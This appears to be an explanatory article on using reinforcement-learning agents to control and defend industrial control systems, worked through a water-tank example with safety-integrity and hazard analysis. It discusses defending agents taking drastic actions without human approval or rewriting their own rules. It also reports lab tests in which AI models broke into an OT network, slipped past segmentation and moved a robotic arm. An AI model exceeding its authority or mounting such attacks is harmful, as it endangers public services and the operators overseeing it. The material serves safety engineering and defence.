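# Reinforcement-learning agents in industrial control systems: verification, security and assurance standards

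## What industrial control systems are and what learned agents do in them

An industrial control system is the combination of instruments, computers and networks that runs a physical process in, for example, a water works, power grid, refinery or bottling line. Engineers group these systems with building automation, transport systems and similar equipment under the name operational technology (OT). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines OT broadly, as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage other devices that do. Office computing, or information technology (IT), handles data rather than controlling physical equipment.

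Most control systems follow rules that an engineer wrote. Researchers and a few plant operators also use agents that learn their rules through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error. Some of these agents, called learned controllers, run the industrial process itself, for instance by setting the speed of a pump. Others, called defending agents, respond to intrusions in the control network, for instance by resetting a machine that an attacker has taken over. A wrong action by either type can cause an outage, damage or injury.

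### From the sensor to the valve

A tank that supplies a small town with water might have a pressure sensor at the bottom that measures the depth and converts it to an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps. If the sensor covers depths from 0 to 5 metres, 2.5 metres of water gives 12 milliamps. An empty tank gives 4 milliamps, so a reading of zero points to a broken wire. The current runs to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and breakers. Many times a second, the PLC reads its inputs, runs its control program and writes its outputs. The program compares the measured depth with a target, called the setpoint, and calculates how far to open the inlet valve.

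A server collects the level from the PLC every second or so and sends it to the operator display, or human-machine interface (HMI), which people use to watch and command the process. This supervisory layer is usually called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). If the operator sees a level of 2.5 metres and wants 3, they type in the new setpoint, the server writes it into the PLC's memory, and on its next cycle the PLC sends a larger current to the valve. The valve opens, the water rises, and the sensor's current rises with it. The operator knows the water level only from a number that has come through a sensor, a PLC, a network and a server, and a fault or an intruder at any of those points can make that number wrong.

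A few figures turn this into something to calculate with, the sample tank. Let h be the level in metres. Let u be the inflow, from 0 with the inlet valve shut to 1 with it fully open, and let d be the town's demand, which wanders between 0.3 and 0.5 and which nobody at the water works controls. Each minute the level changes from h to

h + (u − d)/2

so one unit of net inflow, kept up for a minute, adds half a metre. Safe levels run from 1 to 4 metres. Below 1 the town may lose pressure, and above 4 the tank overflows. Setting u equal to d holds the level steady. The fastest possible rise is (1 − 0.3)/2 = 0.35 metres a minute, and the fastest fall is 0.5/2 = 0.25 metres a minute. From 2.5 metres, then, a valve stuck open at low demand brings the water to 3.9 metres after four minutes and over the limit in the fifth. A valve stuck shut at high demand takes six minutes to bring it down to exactly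 1 metre.

Engineers sort a plant's equipment into the levels of the Purdue model, which came out of Purdue University in the 1990s. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from seven countries including the US, still use the model to organise their advice on AI. The levels below follow CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), but the water works example is an addition.

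| Level | Equipment | In the water works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors, valves, motors | Level sensor and inlet valve |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as PLCs | The PLC that positions the valve |
| 2 | Supervision of one process: SCADA, operator displays | The screen that shows the tank |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site, including historians (databases of past measurements) | A year of levels and demand |
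| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Billing and e-mail |

The levels matter for security because traffic between them should pass through a few guarded points. An attacker with a stolen e-mail password starts at level 4 or 5 and has to work down to level 2 or 1 before they can move a valve. If a PLC has its own internet connection, an attacker can reach it without going through the levels above.

A safety trip is an automatic function, separate from the normal control hierarchy, that brings the process to a safe state when the process crosses a limit. In the tank, it could be a float switch near the brim that cuts the power to a second inlet valve, which a spring then closes. The float switch, wiring and valve are used only for the trip, so a failed PLC, a mistaken operator or a badly trained agent should not be able to disable it. Standards grade the reliability that such a function needs by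 safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A trip can cause other problems, however. Closing the inlet prevents an overflow, but the town keeps drawing water, so the tank runs low unless someone restores the inflow.

### Safety, security and the cost of a reboot

To plant engineers, safety means that the process does no physical harm. Security means that nobody interferes with the system without authority, and CISA describes it as the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems. Either can fail without the other. A corroded valve that sticks open is unsafe even if there is no intruder, and a thief who copies the plant's wiring diagrams breaches security without causing physical harm. The two can also conflict. Locking an account after five wrong passwords is good security, but it is dangerous if it locks out an operator trying to stop a pump.

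In the summer of 2026, security breaches at American water utilities had physical effects. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) dates the first reports to 27 July, and by 30 July utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents. The attackers reached PLCs that were open to the internet and changed the devices' network addresses and passwords. Operators could no longer monitor their equipment and in some cases could not control it. Some utilities had flooding and others lost pressure, which can let untreated ground water seep into the pipes. The severity depended partly on whether the PLC only monitored equipment or also controlled it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. In a bulletin of 30 July, CISA (2026) added that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long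 periods of manual operation.

The count grew through August. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* reported that a dozen or more states were affected and that officials suspected a link to Iran-backed hackers. By late August, CISA had counted more than 100 water systems targeted in July, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*, and the attackers' identity was still uncertain.

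In an office, the usual response to a suspect machine is to disconnect or restart it, and the user loses a few minutes. When a PLC restarts, it stops running its control program and its outputs commonly fall back to a preset state, often "off", while the physical process continues. Suppose a reboot and the checks after it take the tank's PLC out of action for five minutes, with the inlet valve shut and demand at its highest. The water level falls by 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 metres. If the tank starts at 2.5 metres, it ends at 1.25 and the town's supply is unaffected. If it starts at 2.0 metres, it ends at 0.75, below the safe limit. Whether the restart is safe therefore depends on the starting water level, which office procedures don't cover.

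The problem is worse in larger plants, where one stopped pump can trip the equipment upstream and downstream of it, and a tripped furnace or turbine needs a slow, ordered restart. Defenders' routine work carries this risk too. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, notes that testing and upgrading control systems can disrupt essential services, and that industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack may interrupt operations.

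### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning has four basic parts. The state describes the situation at a given moment. For the sample tank, it is the level h, perhaps with the current demand. The action is what the agent can set, here the inflow u. The reward is a number that scores each step, for example one point for a minute within safe levels, less the cost of electricity for pumping. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions.

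Training normally takes place in a simulator because an untrained policy could disrupt a town's water supply. For example, the simulator might start the tank at 2 metres, and the policy, which is close to random at first, might output an inflow of 0.9. With demand at 0.4, the simulator computes the next level as 2 + (0.9 − 0.4)/2 = 2.25 metres and returns a reward. This repeats for thousands or millions of steps. The training algorithm periodically adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely and the others less likely. It is never given the correct inflow for any step.

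What the algorithm tries to maximise is usually written

J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where π is the policy, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count a little less. The E stands for expected value, the average over everything chance might do, such as the swings in demand. That average is the source of a difficulty that occupies most of the work on safe learned control.

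A bold policy for the tank keeps the water close to the 4-metre limit, because filling the tank at night, when electricity is cheap, saves money. It earns 1.00 points a minute before penalties. A cautious policy leaves more room at the top and earns 0.98. About once in 100,000 minutes, or every ten weeks, the bold policy lets the tank overflow, and the designer has set a penalty of 1,000 points for this. Its average is then 1.00 − 1,000/100,000 = 0.99 points a minute. This is still higher than the cautious policy's average, so a training algorithm that works perfectly will select the bold policy despite the overflows.

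Raising the penalty above 2,000 points reverses the calculated ranking, but the algorithm can react to the penalty only if an overflow happens during training. If overflows occur independently at that rate, a run of 50,000 simulated minutes has about a 61 per cent chance of containing none, and the bold policy then looks flawless. A neural network also produces an output for every input, including situations that never came up in the simulator, and training does not ensure that those outputs are sensible. Even an accurately measured high score is therefore weak evidence about the rare actions that empty or flood the tank.

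### The controller's job and the defender's job

A learned controller acts repeatedly, in small steps. On the sample tank, it might set the inflow to 0.45 for the next minute, read the new level, and set the inflow again. One poor choice rarely matters, because the level cannot move by more than 0.35 metres before the next decision, but harm builds up over a series of choices. The policy and the process form a closed loop, in which each affects the other over time.

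A defending agent may do nothing for weeks and then take one action with a large effect. Its inputs are alerts, log-ins and traffic volumes, and its actions include resetting a workstation, blocking a connection or cutting a PLC off from the network. It cannot observe the true state, meaning which machines the intruder holds, and must infer it from these inputs, so its task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an agent of this kind trained on 14 days of traffic. The agent reads six counts of network packets and uses them to decide whether to reboot a live process. Packet counts alone do not show how much water is in a tank, so an agent with no other input could not tell the harmless reboot at 2.5 metres from the harmful one at 2.0 metres.

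AI is not yet commonly used for either job in a plant. The uses that CISA lists at levels 0 to 3 are mostly prediction and advice: spotting odd readings, forecasting when a machine will need maintenance, and recommending a step to an operator. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, appear mainly at levels 4 and 5, and the agencies write that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They advise limiting active control by any type of AI unless a human is in the loop, partly for safety and partly because AI systems may respond too slowly for the process.

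### Why operators want autonomous defence

Attackers have targeted physical processes for at least a decade. In December 2016, the malware Industroyer opened circuit breakers at a substation near Kyiv and blacked out part of the city for about an hour. Triton, discovered in 2017 after it shut down part of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, was built to reprogram the safety trip system. In January 2024, attackers used FrostyGoop to send false commands to heating controllers in Lviv, leaving about 600 apartment buildings without heat for about two days in freezing weather.

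Operations like these required people who understood both hacking and the particular equipment, and few people ever understood both. Experts interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) say that OT's specialised nature used to deter many hackers, and that AI is now lowering that barrier. They also think AI gives defenders tools they never had before.

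The most concrete evidence of what AI can do for attackers comes from tests that Booz Allen, an American consulting and defence contractor, made public in October 2026. The company built an isolated testbed in its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, to represent a manufacturing plant. It contained hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a SCADA system, a motor drive and a robotic arm, arranged in layered zones as in a working factory. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* that the testers gave leading AI models the boundaries of the network but no engineering documents, code or guidance on OT. The models had to pause for human approval before anything physical happened.

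The AI models met every objective in all eight scenarios. In the last one, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control and moved it. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) gives the most widely quoted figure, just over 16 minutes from breaching the outer perimeter to reaching the industrial control network. The models mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords, as a skilled engineer could have done, but a single run did work that had previously taken several specialists days. Firewalls, segmentation and monitoring tools slowed the models or flagged them, but the models often found another route. Some simple local defences held for a while. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run an equipment setting blocked a remote motor start.

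Booz Allen, which sells cyber defence, designed the laboratory plant and chose the objectives, and the 16 minutes come from one run. Results were more uneven in a second test that month, in which the security company Frenos asked ten unnamed models to construct complete attack plans against industrial systems, in 2,520 attempts. Three models succeeded about 90 per cent of the time, Sabin reports, while three that Frenos counted as frontier models succeeded between 17.9 and 31.9 per cent of the time. The test covered only planning, and the fairly simple setup around the models may have lowered their scores. There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. According to Pogorelec, the security firm Dragos reported in May 2026 that an intruder in several Mexican government networks had used commercial AI to identify a water-sector management interface as a route towards OT, but there was no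 evidence that the intruder reached the control systems.

The case for autonomous defence rests on comparing such attack times with human response times. Booz Allen's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* reports that a conventional security team needed 45 minutes to get from the first alert to the incident commander's approval, while an automated attacker took over the whole office network domain in six minutes. These figures warrant some caution because they come from a vendor's research for one of its own products. But even a team three times as fast would take 15 minutes to reach approval, about as long as the quickest laboratory run took to reach the control network. After that, the speed of the physical process determines how soon damage occurs. An intruder who can hold the sample tank's valve open at low demand can flood it from a level of 2.5 metres within five minutes.

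Some attacks call for simple precautions rather than a fast response. In the summer 2026 attacks, the utilities' PLCs were reachable from the internet. The FBI and EPA recommend taking the PLC off the public internet, setting a strong password, turning its key switch to the position that blocks program changes, and practising running the plant by hand. None of these measures needs a learned agent or risks a reboot on a false alarm. If an agent is justified, it is against intruders who get past these measures and move faster than a person can approve a response. Following the advice to keep a human in the loop, with a 45-minute wait for permission, would remove the speed that justified using the agent, but letting it act without permission could mean restarting the tank's PLC with the water at 2.0 metres.

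## Decide what the agent may do and what must never happen

A plant owner can give an agent different authority over different actions, so the owner doesn't have to choose either a 45-minute wait or an unsupervised restart for all of them. Four levels of authority cover most designs. An agent that may only observe collects traffic and alerts and shows them to people. An agent that may recommend also proposes an action, such as restarting the tank's PLC, and leaves it to a person to carry out. An agent that acts after approval prepares the restart and runs it once a person agrees. An agent that acts alone restarts the PLC without asking, and the operators find out as it happens or later.

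Published autonomy scales draw the lines between levels in slightly different places. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which adapts an older scale from human-factors research, distinguishes two levels at which the agent acts alone. Under bounded autonomy, the agent works within limits that a named person set in advance, and a supervisor can veto or stop it. Under full autonomy, people learn of its actions afterwards or not at all. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adds a halt state, which an operator must be able to trigger through at least two independent channels. At the top level of *Self-Healing by design* (2026), the system may change its own predefined rules. A rule against restarting the PLC at low water gives no protection if the agent can rewrite it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lets only people change the limits.

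### The dispute over human approval

The main argument for autonomy is speed. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, found that in 2025 criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first machine they broke into, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. Those figures aren't specific to industrial networks. Industrial defenders work more slowly. In a 2025 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, they detected 49 per cent of incidents within 24 hours and contained 55 per cent within 48 hours.

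Night staffing widens the gap between how quickly an intruder can cause harm and how quickly an operator can respond. Suppose a small water works has one operator on call, who needs 20 minutes to wake up, log in and make sense of an alert. If an intruder can make the tank overflow within five minutes, it may have been overflowing for 15 minutes by the time the operator understands the alert.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that attacking agents mostly run without human approval, while most defending agents keep a person in the loop. Part of the reason is that many attacking agents run in sandboxes, where mistakes do no harm, whereas a defending agent's mistake in a real plant can cause damage.

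The argument for requiring approval starts with that consequence. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that operators supply context the system lacks. Kang and colleagues describe an example from office computing in which an agent sees hundreds of files being renamed on an important server, takes it for ransomware and isolates the machine. The renaming was an approved data migration, and the isolation cuts off a service that customers use. At the water works, an engineer who loads a new program into the PLC on a Sunday produces much the same traffic as an intruder doing so, but the operator who booked the engineer can tell the difference at once.

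Human approval helps only if the reviewer has time to consider each action and keeps checking carefully. Research by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, shows that experts as well as novices stop checking automation that is usually right. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* predicts that, at high volume, auditing a sample of an agent's bounded actions would catch more errors than asking someone to approve every one. Nobody has yet tested this prediction on security agents, but it points to a real weakness in requiring approval for every action.

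Kang and colleagues suggest measuring oversight as the probability that a qualified person could override an action within a set time, estimated from acknowledgement logs and on-call records. If the night operator answers 12 of 20 surprise drills within four minutes, that probability is about 0.6 for actions that allow four minutes. The plant formally has a person in the loop, but about 40% of the time nobody would respond soon enough to override the agent at night.

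### A different answer for each action

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses five properties of an action to set the maximum authority an agent should have over it: the harm if the action is wrong, how quickly someone can undo it, how the time available compares with the time a competent person needs, whether an independent check exists, and how easily an attacker could shape the agent's inputs. Blocking a network address for an hour is easy to undo, so the agent can do it without approval, within set limits. It can isolate a production machine on the same terms only if someone has tested automatic restoration. Otherwise it needs approval. The framework covers software. According to the paper, physical systems need separate treatment because many of their actions cannot be undone.

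*Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a catalogue that defines every permitted action before the agent goes into service. Each entry lists the equipment affected, the side effects, the approval needed, the maximum duration and how to reverse the action. "Increase passive logging on the Cell 2 gateway for 30 minutes" is specific enough to include, but "Block suspicious traffic" is too vague because it doesn't specify which traffic, for how long or who must approve it.

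Restarting the tank's PLC shows how much detail such an entry needs. If the inlet valve closes when the PLC stops, the five-minute restart can lower the level by 1.25 metres, so the tank must start at 2.25 metres or higher to ensure the level doesn't fall below 1 metre. Some valves hold their last position instead. If the valve was fully open and demand is low, the level rises by 5 × 0.35 = 1.75 metres, so the tank must start at 2.25 metres or lower to ensure the level doesn't rise above 4. An engineer who doesn't know what the valve does can approve a restart only at exactly 2.25 metres, which is impractical. The rest of this example assumes that the valve closes when the PLC stops.

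The table gives one reasonable allocation for the water works.

| Action by the defending agent | Harm if it is a mistake | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Record more traffic for 30 minutes | Some wasted storage | Act alone |
| Block one remote log-in for an hour | A contractor has to wait | Act alone, with automatic expiry |
| Reset the operator display | Operators lose their view of the tank | After approval |
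| Restart the tank's PLC | Nothing controls the level for five minutes | After approval, or alone above 2.25 metres once engineers have tested the restart |
| Isolate the control network | Remote commands no longer arrive | After approval |
| Change the safety trip | The last protection may fail | Never |

Withholding drastic actions from the agent may weaken the defence less than expected. Ghanem simulated 1,000 attacks on a factory with 74 networked devices. The agent could raise monitoring, demand stronger log-ins or set up decoys, but could not block critical traffic without approval. Attackers reached the physical process in 3.3 per cent of the runs, against 24.7 per cent with fixed defences and 7.1 per cent with defences that reacted at fixed thresholds. But the simulation assumed reliable data from the network, and the agent still took 90 simulated minutes on average to contain an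 attack. An intruder as fast as the fastest in Booz Allen's laboratory would have reached the control network long before then, so the table allows a pre-approved restart.

### How the defender's own actions cause harm

*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) describes an agent that learned from 14 days of network traffic when to reboot a live process. The agent can reset one of three supervisory machines, reset the control of one of two water tanks, or reset everything. During training, it loses 2 points for resetting a machine, 3 for resetting a process, and 10 per time step for each process the attacker has corrupted.

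The average penalty for waiting one step exceeds the penalty for a reset once the probability of corruption passes just 30 per cent. A reset carries a 3-point penalty whatever the water level, so training does not distinguish a restart at 2.0 metres from one at 2.5 metres. Le and Stadler acknowledge that their work does not yet consider operational safety. Raising the reset penalty would make the agent more reluctant to reset at every water level without teaching it which restarts are dangerous.

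Three of the defender's possible actions deserve particular attention:

- Resetting the display removes the operators' view. If it is down for three minutes, the level can rise by just over a metre unseen. An old reading that stays on the screen after the reset is worse than a blank screen, because nobody knows to distrust it.
- Resetting a PLC interrupts control. In Le and Stadler's system the PLC also comes back with a new network address, which the other machines have to receive before they can talk to it again. A mistake there turns a short interruption into a long one.
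- Isolating a network segment keeps the intruder's commands out and the operators' commands too. An operator in a control room across town who tries to close the valve may find that the shutdown command never arrives. Ghanem therefore forbids changes to network segmentation during an emergency unless someone has approved them in advance.

Engineers have standard methods for finding such harms. In a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a team goes through the design piece by piece and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "late" to each quantity. For a tank, "no inflow" leads to an empty tank and "more inflow" to an overflow. The team then looks for causes and safeguards. HAZOP works well on pipes and pumps, but the team can more easily miss damage caused by a command that is wrong at that moment, even though every component works correctly.

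STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, focuses on commands. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists four steps: define the losses and hazards, model who controls what, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how each could occur. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives four ways a command can be unsafe: it is not given when needed, it is given when it creates a hazard, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. The row below covers the command to restart the PLC.

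| Part of the row | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | L-1: the town loses its water supply |
| Hazard | H-1: the tank level is below 1 metre [L-1] |
| Controller and command | Defending agent: restart PLC |
| Unsafe if absent | The agent does not restart the PLC while an intruder is using it to hold the inlet shut [H-1] |
| Unsafe if given | The agent restarts the PLC while the level is below 2.25 metres [H-1] |
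| Unsafe timing or order | The agent restarts the PLC before it has blocked the intruder's log-in, and the intruder shuts the inlet again [H-1] |
| Unsafe duration | Not applicable, because a restart is a single command; bringing the PLC back into service has its own row |
| Constraint, from "unsafe if given" | The agent must not restart the PLC while the level is below 2.25 metres |
| Loss scenario | The level is 2.0 metres. The agent sees suspicious packet counts and has no level reading, so it restarts the PLC. The level falls to 0.75 metres |

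The analyst describes each unsafe action by naming the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. Leveson and Thomas insist that the context describe the true state of the world, such as "while the level is below 2.25 metres". A phrase like "while the agent wrongly believes the level is high" belongs in the loss scenario, which explains how the mistake arose. The analyst then inverts the unsafe action to get a constraint.

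The same constraint can fail in other ways. An intruder may have frozen the agent's level reading at 2.8 metres, or the reading may have been correct only before the display server restarted. The restart may take eight minutes instead of five, in which case even 2.25 metres is too low. The remedies are, respectively, a level sensor the intruder cannot reach, a time stamp on every reading, and a measured restart time. Leveson and Thomas also ask whether an adversary could introduce each flaw. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a draft of the next edition of the general safety standard IEC 61508, likewise requires hazard analysis to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions.

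### From hazards to requirements

A hazard analysis may produce a sentence such as "the agent shall keep the tank safe", which can be interpreted in too many ways. Temporal logic is a notation for writing precise statements about behaviour over time, which software can check against a recording or a mathematical model. G means "at every moment", F≤5 means "at some moment within the next five minutes", and an arrow means "if this, then that". The sample tank needs three requirements, each of a different kind.

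Some conditions must always hold. In words, the level always stays between 1 and 4 metres:

G (1 ≤ h ≤ 4)

This assumes that the level starts in that range, that demand stays between 0.3 and 0.5, that the sensor reads correctly and that the valve responds correctly to commands. Under these assumptions, a controller can meet the requirement, because fully opening the inlet raises the level even at the highest demand and closing it lowers the level even at the lowest. If a burst main pushed demand to 1.2, the level would fall by 0.1 metres a minute even with the inlet fully open, and no controller could prevent it.

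The first requirement would let the tank's level stay at 1.1 metres indefinitely, where a short interruption could cause trouble. The second requirement is that whenever the level drops below 1.5 metres, it must return to at least 2 metres within five minutes.

G (h < 1.5 → F≤5 (h ≥ 2))

It depends on the assumptions above and on the PLC running. At the highest demand, full inflow adds 0.25 metres a minute, so the level takes four minutes to rise from 1 metre to 2, a minute less than the limit.

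Valves sometimes stick and sensors sometimes fail, so the other assumptions don't always hold. A third requirement covers those cases by limiting the chance that the tank overflows in any one year to below 0.0001.

P<0.0001 [F≤1 year (h > 4)]

The assumptions here are numerical and cover how often the level goes out of control, how often the operator and the trip fail to stop it, and whether those failures are independent.

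The constraint from the STPA row can be written in the same notation as G (restart → h ≥ 2.25). It assumes that the restart takes at most five minutes, the inlet closes and demand is at most 0.5. Because the constraint involves only one command and one measurement, a shield can enforce it by checking h before each restart.

### The safety trip and its integrity level

The probability requirement depends heavily on the safety trip and its safety integrity level under IEC 61508. If a safety function is needed no more than once a year, its level depends on the probability that it fails when needed. If it is needed more often or operates continuously, its level depends on the rate of dangerous failures. The low-demand bands in the table come from the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), and the hourly rates come from IEC 61508 itself.

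| SIL | Low demand: probability of failure when needed | Risk reduction | High demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The SIL grade applies to the whole function, from sensor to valve. Suppose the trip on the tank has a 0.005 probability of failing when needed, which puts it in SIL 2. Ordinary parts can achieve about that if someone tests them often enough. A trip can break without anyone noticing until the next test, so its average probability of failure is roughly the rate of hidden dangerous failures multiplied by half the time between tests. The 61508 Association's example data list 0.5 hidden failures per million hours for a pressure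 transmitter and 2.1 for a valve with its actuator and solenoid, for a total of 2.6. With one test a year (every 8,760 hours), the probability is 0.0000026 × 4,380, or about 0.011, so the trip only reaches SIL 1. Testing twice a year halves that to about 0.006, which is in SIL 2.

Redundant sensors and valves reduce risk less than one might expect. The 61508 Association also calculates the risk reduction for a trip with three sensors, any two of which can trigger it, and two valves, either of which is enough. For the same hardware, the risk reduction factor is 777 on the first set of assumptions, 717 after a more careful allowance for faults that hit several sensors at once, and 295 after allowing for tests that miss some faults.

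These figures cover random hardware failures, such as a broken spring or a jammed valve. If a neural network gives the wrong output for some combination of inputs, it will do so every time that combination occurs, and an attacker may be able to produce those inputs. Failure rates from a parts catalogue don't cover this kind of failure, which is a good reason not to make the agent responsible for the trip.

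It is also a reason to keep the agent away from the trip. The trip has its own float switch, wiring and valve, and it must also have no network path through which the agent or an intruder could change its settings. The agent may read the trip's status, but only over a one-way connection from the trip to the agent. Ghanem's design hardwires the safety functions and keeps them outside the agent's reach. Ghanem writes that a reward that discourages unsafe actions "is not a circuit that prevents them", so a penalty in the training reward cannot replace these functions.

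### Adding up the layers

Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511 1* (2017) shows the usual order of protection as a process value climbs: normal control, then an alarm that calls for operator action, then an automatic trip, then a mechanical device such as a relief valve. A layer-of-protection analysis quantifies this protection by multiplying the frequency of the initial problem by the probability that each layer fails.

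Suppose the tank's ordinary control system lets the level climb out of its normal range once in ten years, a frequency of 0.1 a year. A worksheet from the equipment maker ABB uses the same frequency for the failure of a steam control loop. The operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and the trip fails with probability 0.005. The tank then overflows

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00005 times a year

or once in 20,000 years. The water works has decided to tolerate 0.0001 a year, so the design passes with a factor of two in hand.

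If a learned controller replaces the control system and causes one excursion a year, those excursions alone produce 1 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 overflows a year, five times the tolerable figure, even though the operator and the trip are as good as before. If the old causes of trouble remain, they already use half of the allowance, so the agent may cause at most 0.1 excursions a year, or one in ten years. Alternatively, a better trip could handle a total of 1.1 excursions a year, but its probability of failure would have to be about 0.0009, which is SIL 3.

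The agent might also be allowed to reset the alarm display, as a defending agent might be. In the worst case, the same misjudgement that raises the level also blanks the screen, so the operator misses the alarm every time.

| Case | Excursions a year | Operator misses the alarm | Trip fails | Overflows a year | Compared with tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | Half |
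| Agent causes excursions | 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 5 times |
| Agent also blanks the alarm | 1 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 50 times |

The last case matters even in a milder form. If only one excursion in ten coincides with a reset, the operator misses 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 of the alarms, and the overflow rate nearly doubles, to 0.00095. In the worst case, the trip is also needed more than once a year, so it no longer counts as low-demand and its rating has to be recalculated. A separate alarm horn, wired straight to a level switch, is an inexpensive way to remove the problem. If the agent could disable the trip as well, the worst case would be an overflow every year.

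An agent can leave the operator too little time to respond to an alarm, even without touching the display. Suppose the alarm sounds at 3.5 metres. If the inflow exceeds demand by 0.1, the level rises 0.05 metres a minute and the operator has ten minutes. If the agent opens the valve fully at low demand, the operator has less than a minute and a half and can't realistically be expected to succeed nine times in ten. Limiting how far the agent may open the valve therefore protects the operator's time to respond as well as the tank. Even nine successes in ten would cut risk only by a factor of ten, and HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*, guidance for British inspectors, classes instrumented functions that cut risk by that much or less as below SIL 1.

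The float switch guards only against overflow, so no trip stops a mistaken restart that drains the tank. If the agent made that mistake once a year and the operator failed to correct it one time in ten, the town would lose pressure about once a decade. The 2.25-metre rule therefore matters more than the trip.

The calculation so far counts the agent's mistakes but not the attacks it stops. Suppose that once in ten years an intruder drives the level up and falsifies the display, so the operator sees nothing wrong. Even without an agent, that adds 0.1 × 1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 overflows a year, five times the tolerable figure. An agent that stops nine in ten of these attacks cuts this to 0.00005. Adding the 0.00005 from ordinary failures brings the total to exactly 0.0001, which leaves no room for the agent's own errors. Upgrading the trip to a failure probability of 0.0005, in SIL 3, divides both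 contributions by ten. Even an agent that causes one excursion a year would then be acceptable, with a total of 0.00006, but only if it has no authority over the alarm.

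## Build a model of the attack and train the defending agent

The 2.25-metre rule forbids some restarts, but the agent must still judge when a permitted restart is worthwhile. To train it, engineers need a model of how an attack unfolds, how each stage appears in network traffic, and how bad each outcome is. Le and Stadler built such a model for a small water plant and published the details, down to the number of neurons in the policy.

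### The plant, the intruder and the costs

The modelled plant has two water tanks, each with its own PLC. Two operator displays and an engineering workstation supervise the PLCs, and each of these three machines can command both tanks. The intruder already has a foothold in the office network and wants to disrupt the tanks. The intruder and the agent each act once in every 30-second step.

| Part of the plant | State | Cost per step |
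|---|---|---|
| Supervisory machine | Undiscovered by the intruder | 0 |
| | Discovered | 0 |
| | Scanned for weaknesses | 0.2 |
| | Exploited: the intruder has access | 1.5 |
| | Inspected: the intruder has learned how it controls the PLCs | 3.5 |
| Tank process | Working normally | 0 |
| | Corrupted | 10 |

The intruder has to take a machine through its states in order, and can tamper with a tank only from an inspected machine. A reset gives the machine a new network address and new passwords, so it returns to "undiscovered". The agent can wait or carry out one of the six resets described earlier. Resetting a machine adds a penalty of 2 points and resetting a process adds 3, so resetting all three machines and both processes adds 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. The agent is trained to minimize the total penalty over 100 steps, or 50 minutes.

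### Working out where the intruder is

The agent never sees these states. Every 30 seconds it receives six packet counts: one for traffic between the subnets, one for each supervisory machine's traffic with the office network, and one for each PLC's traffic with the supervisory machines. Routine work produces packets too, so a high count may or may not mean an attack. In a POMDP like this one, the agent can keep a belief, meaning a probability for every possible state, and revise it after each observation:

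b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, d) × Σ T(s′ | s, d) b(s) / η

The old belief is b and the new one is b′. T(s′ | s, d) is the probability that the system moves from state s to state s′ when the agent takes action d, and the sum runs over all the old states. Z(o | s′, d) is the probability of observing the counts o in the new state. Dividing by η makes the probabilities add up to 1.

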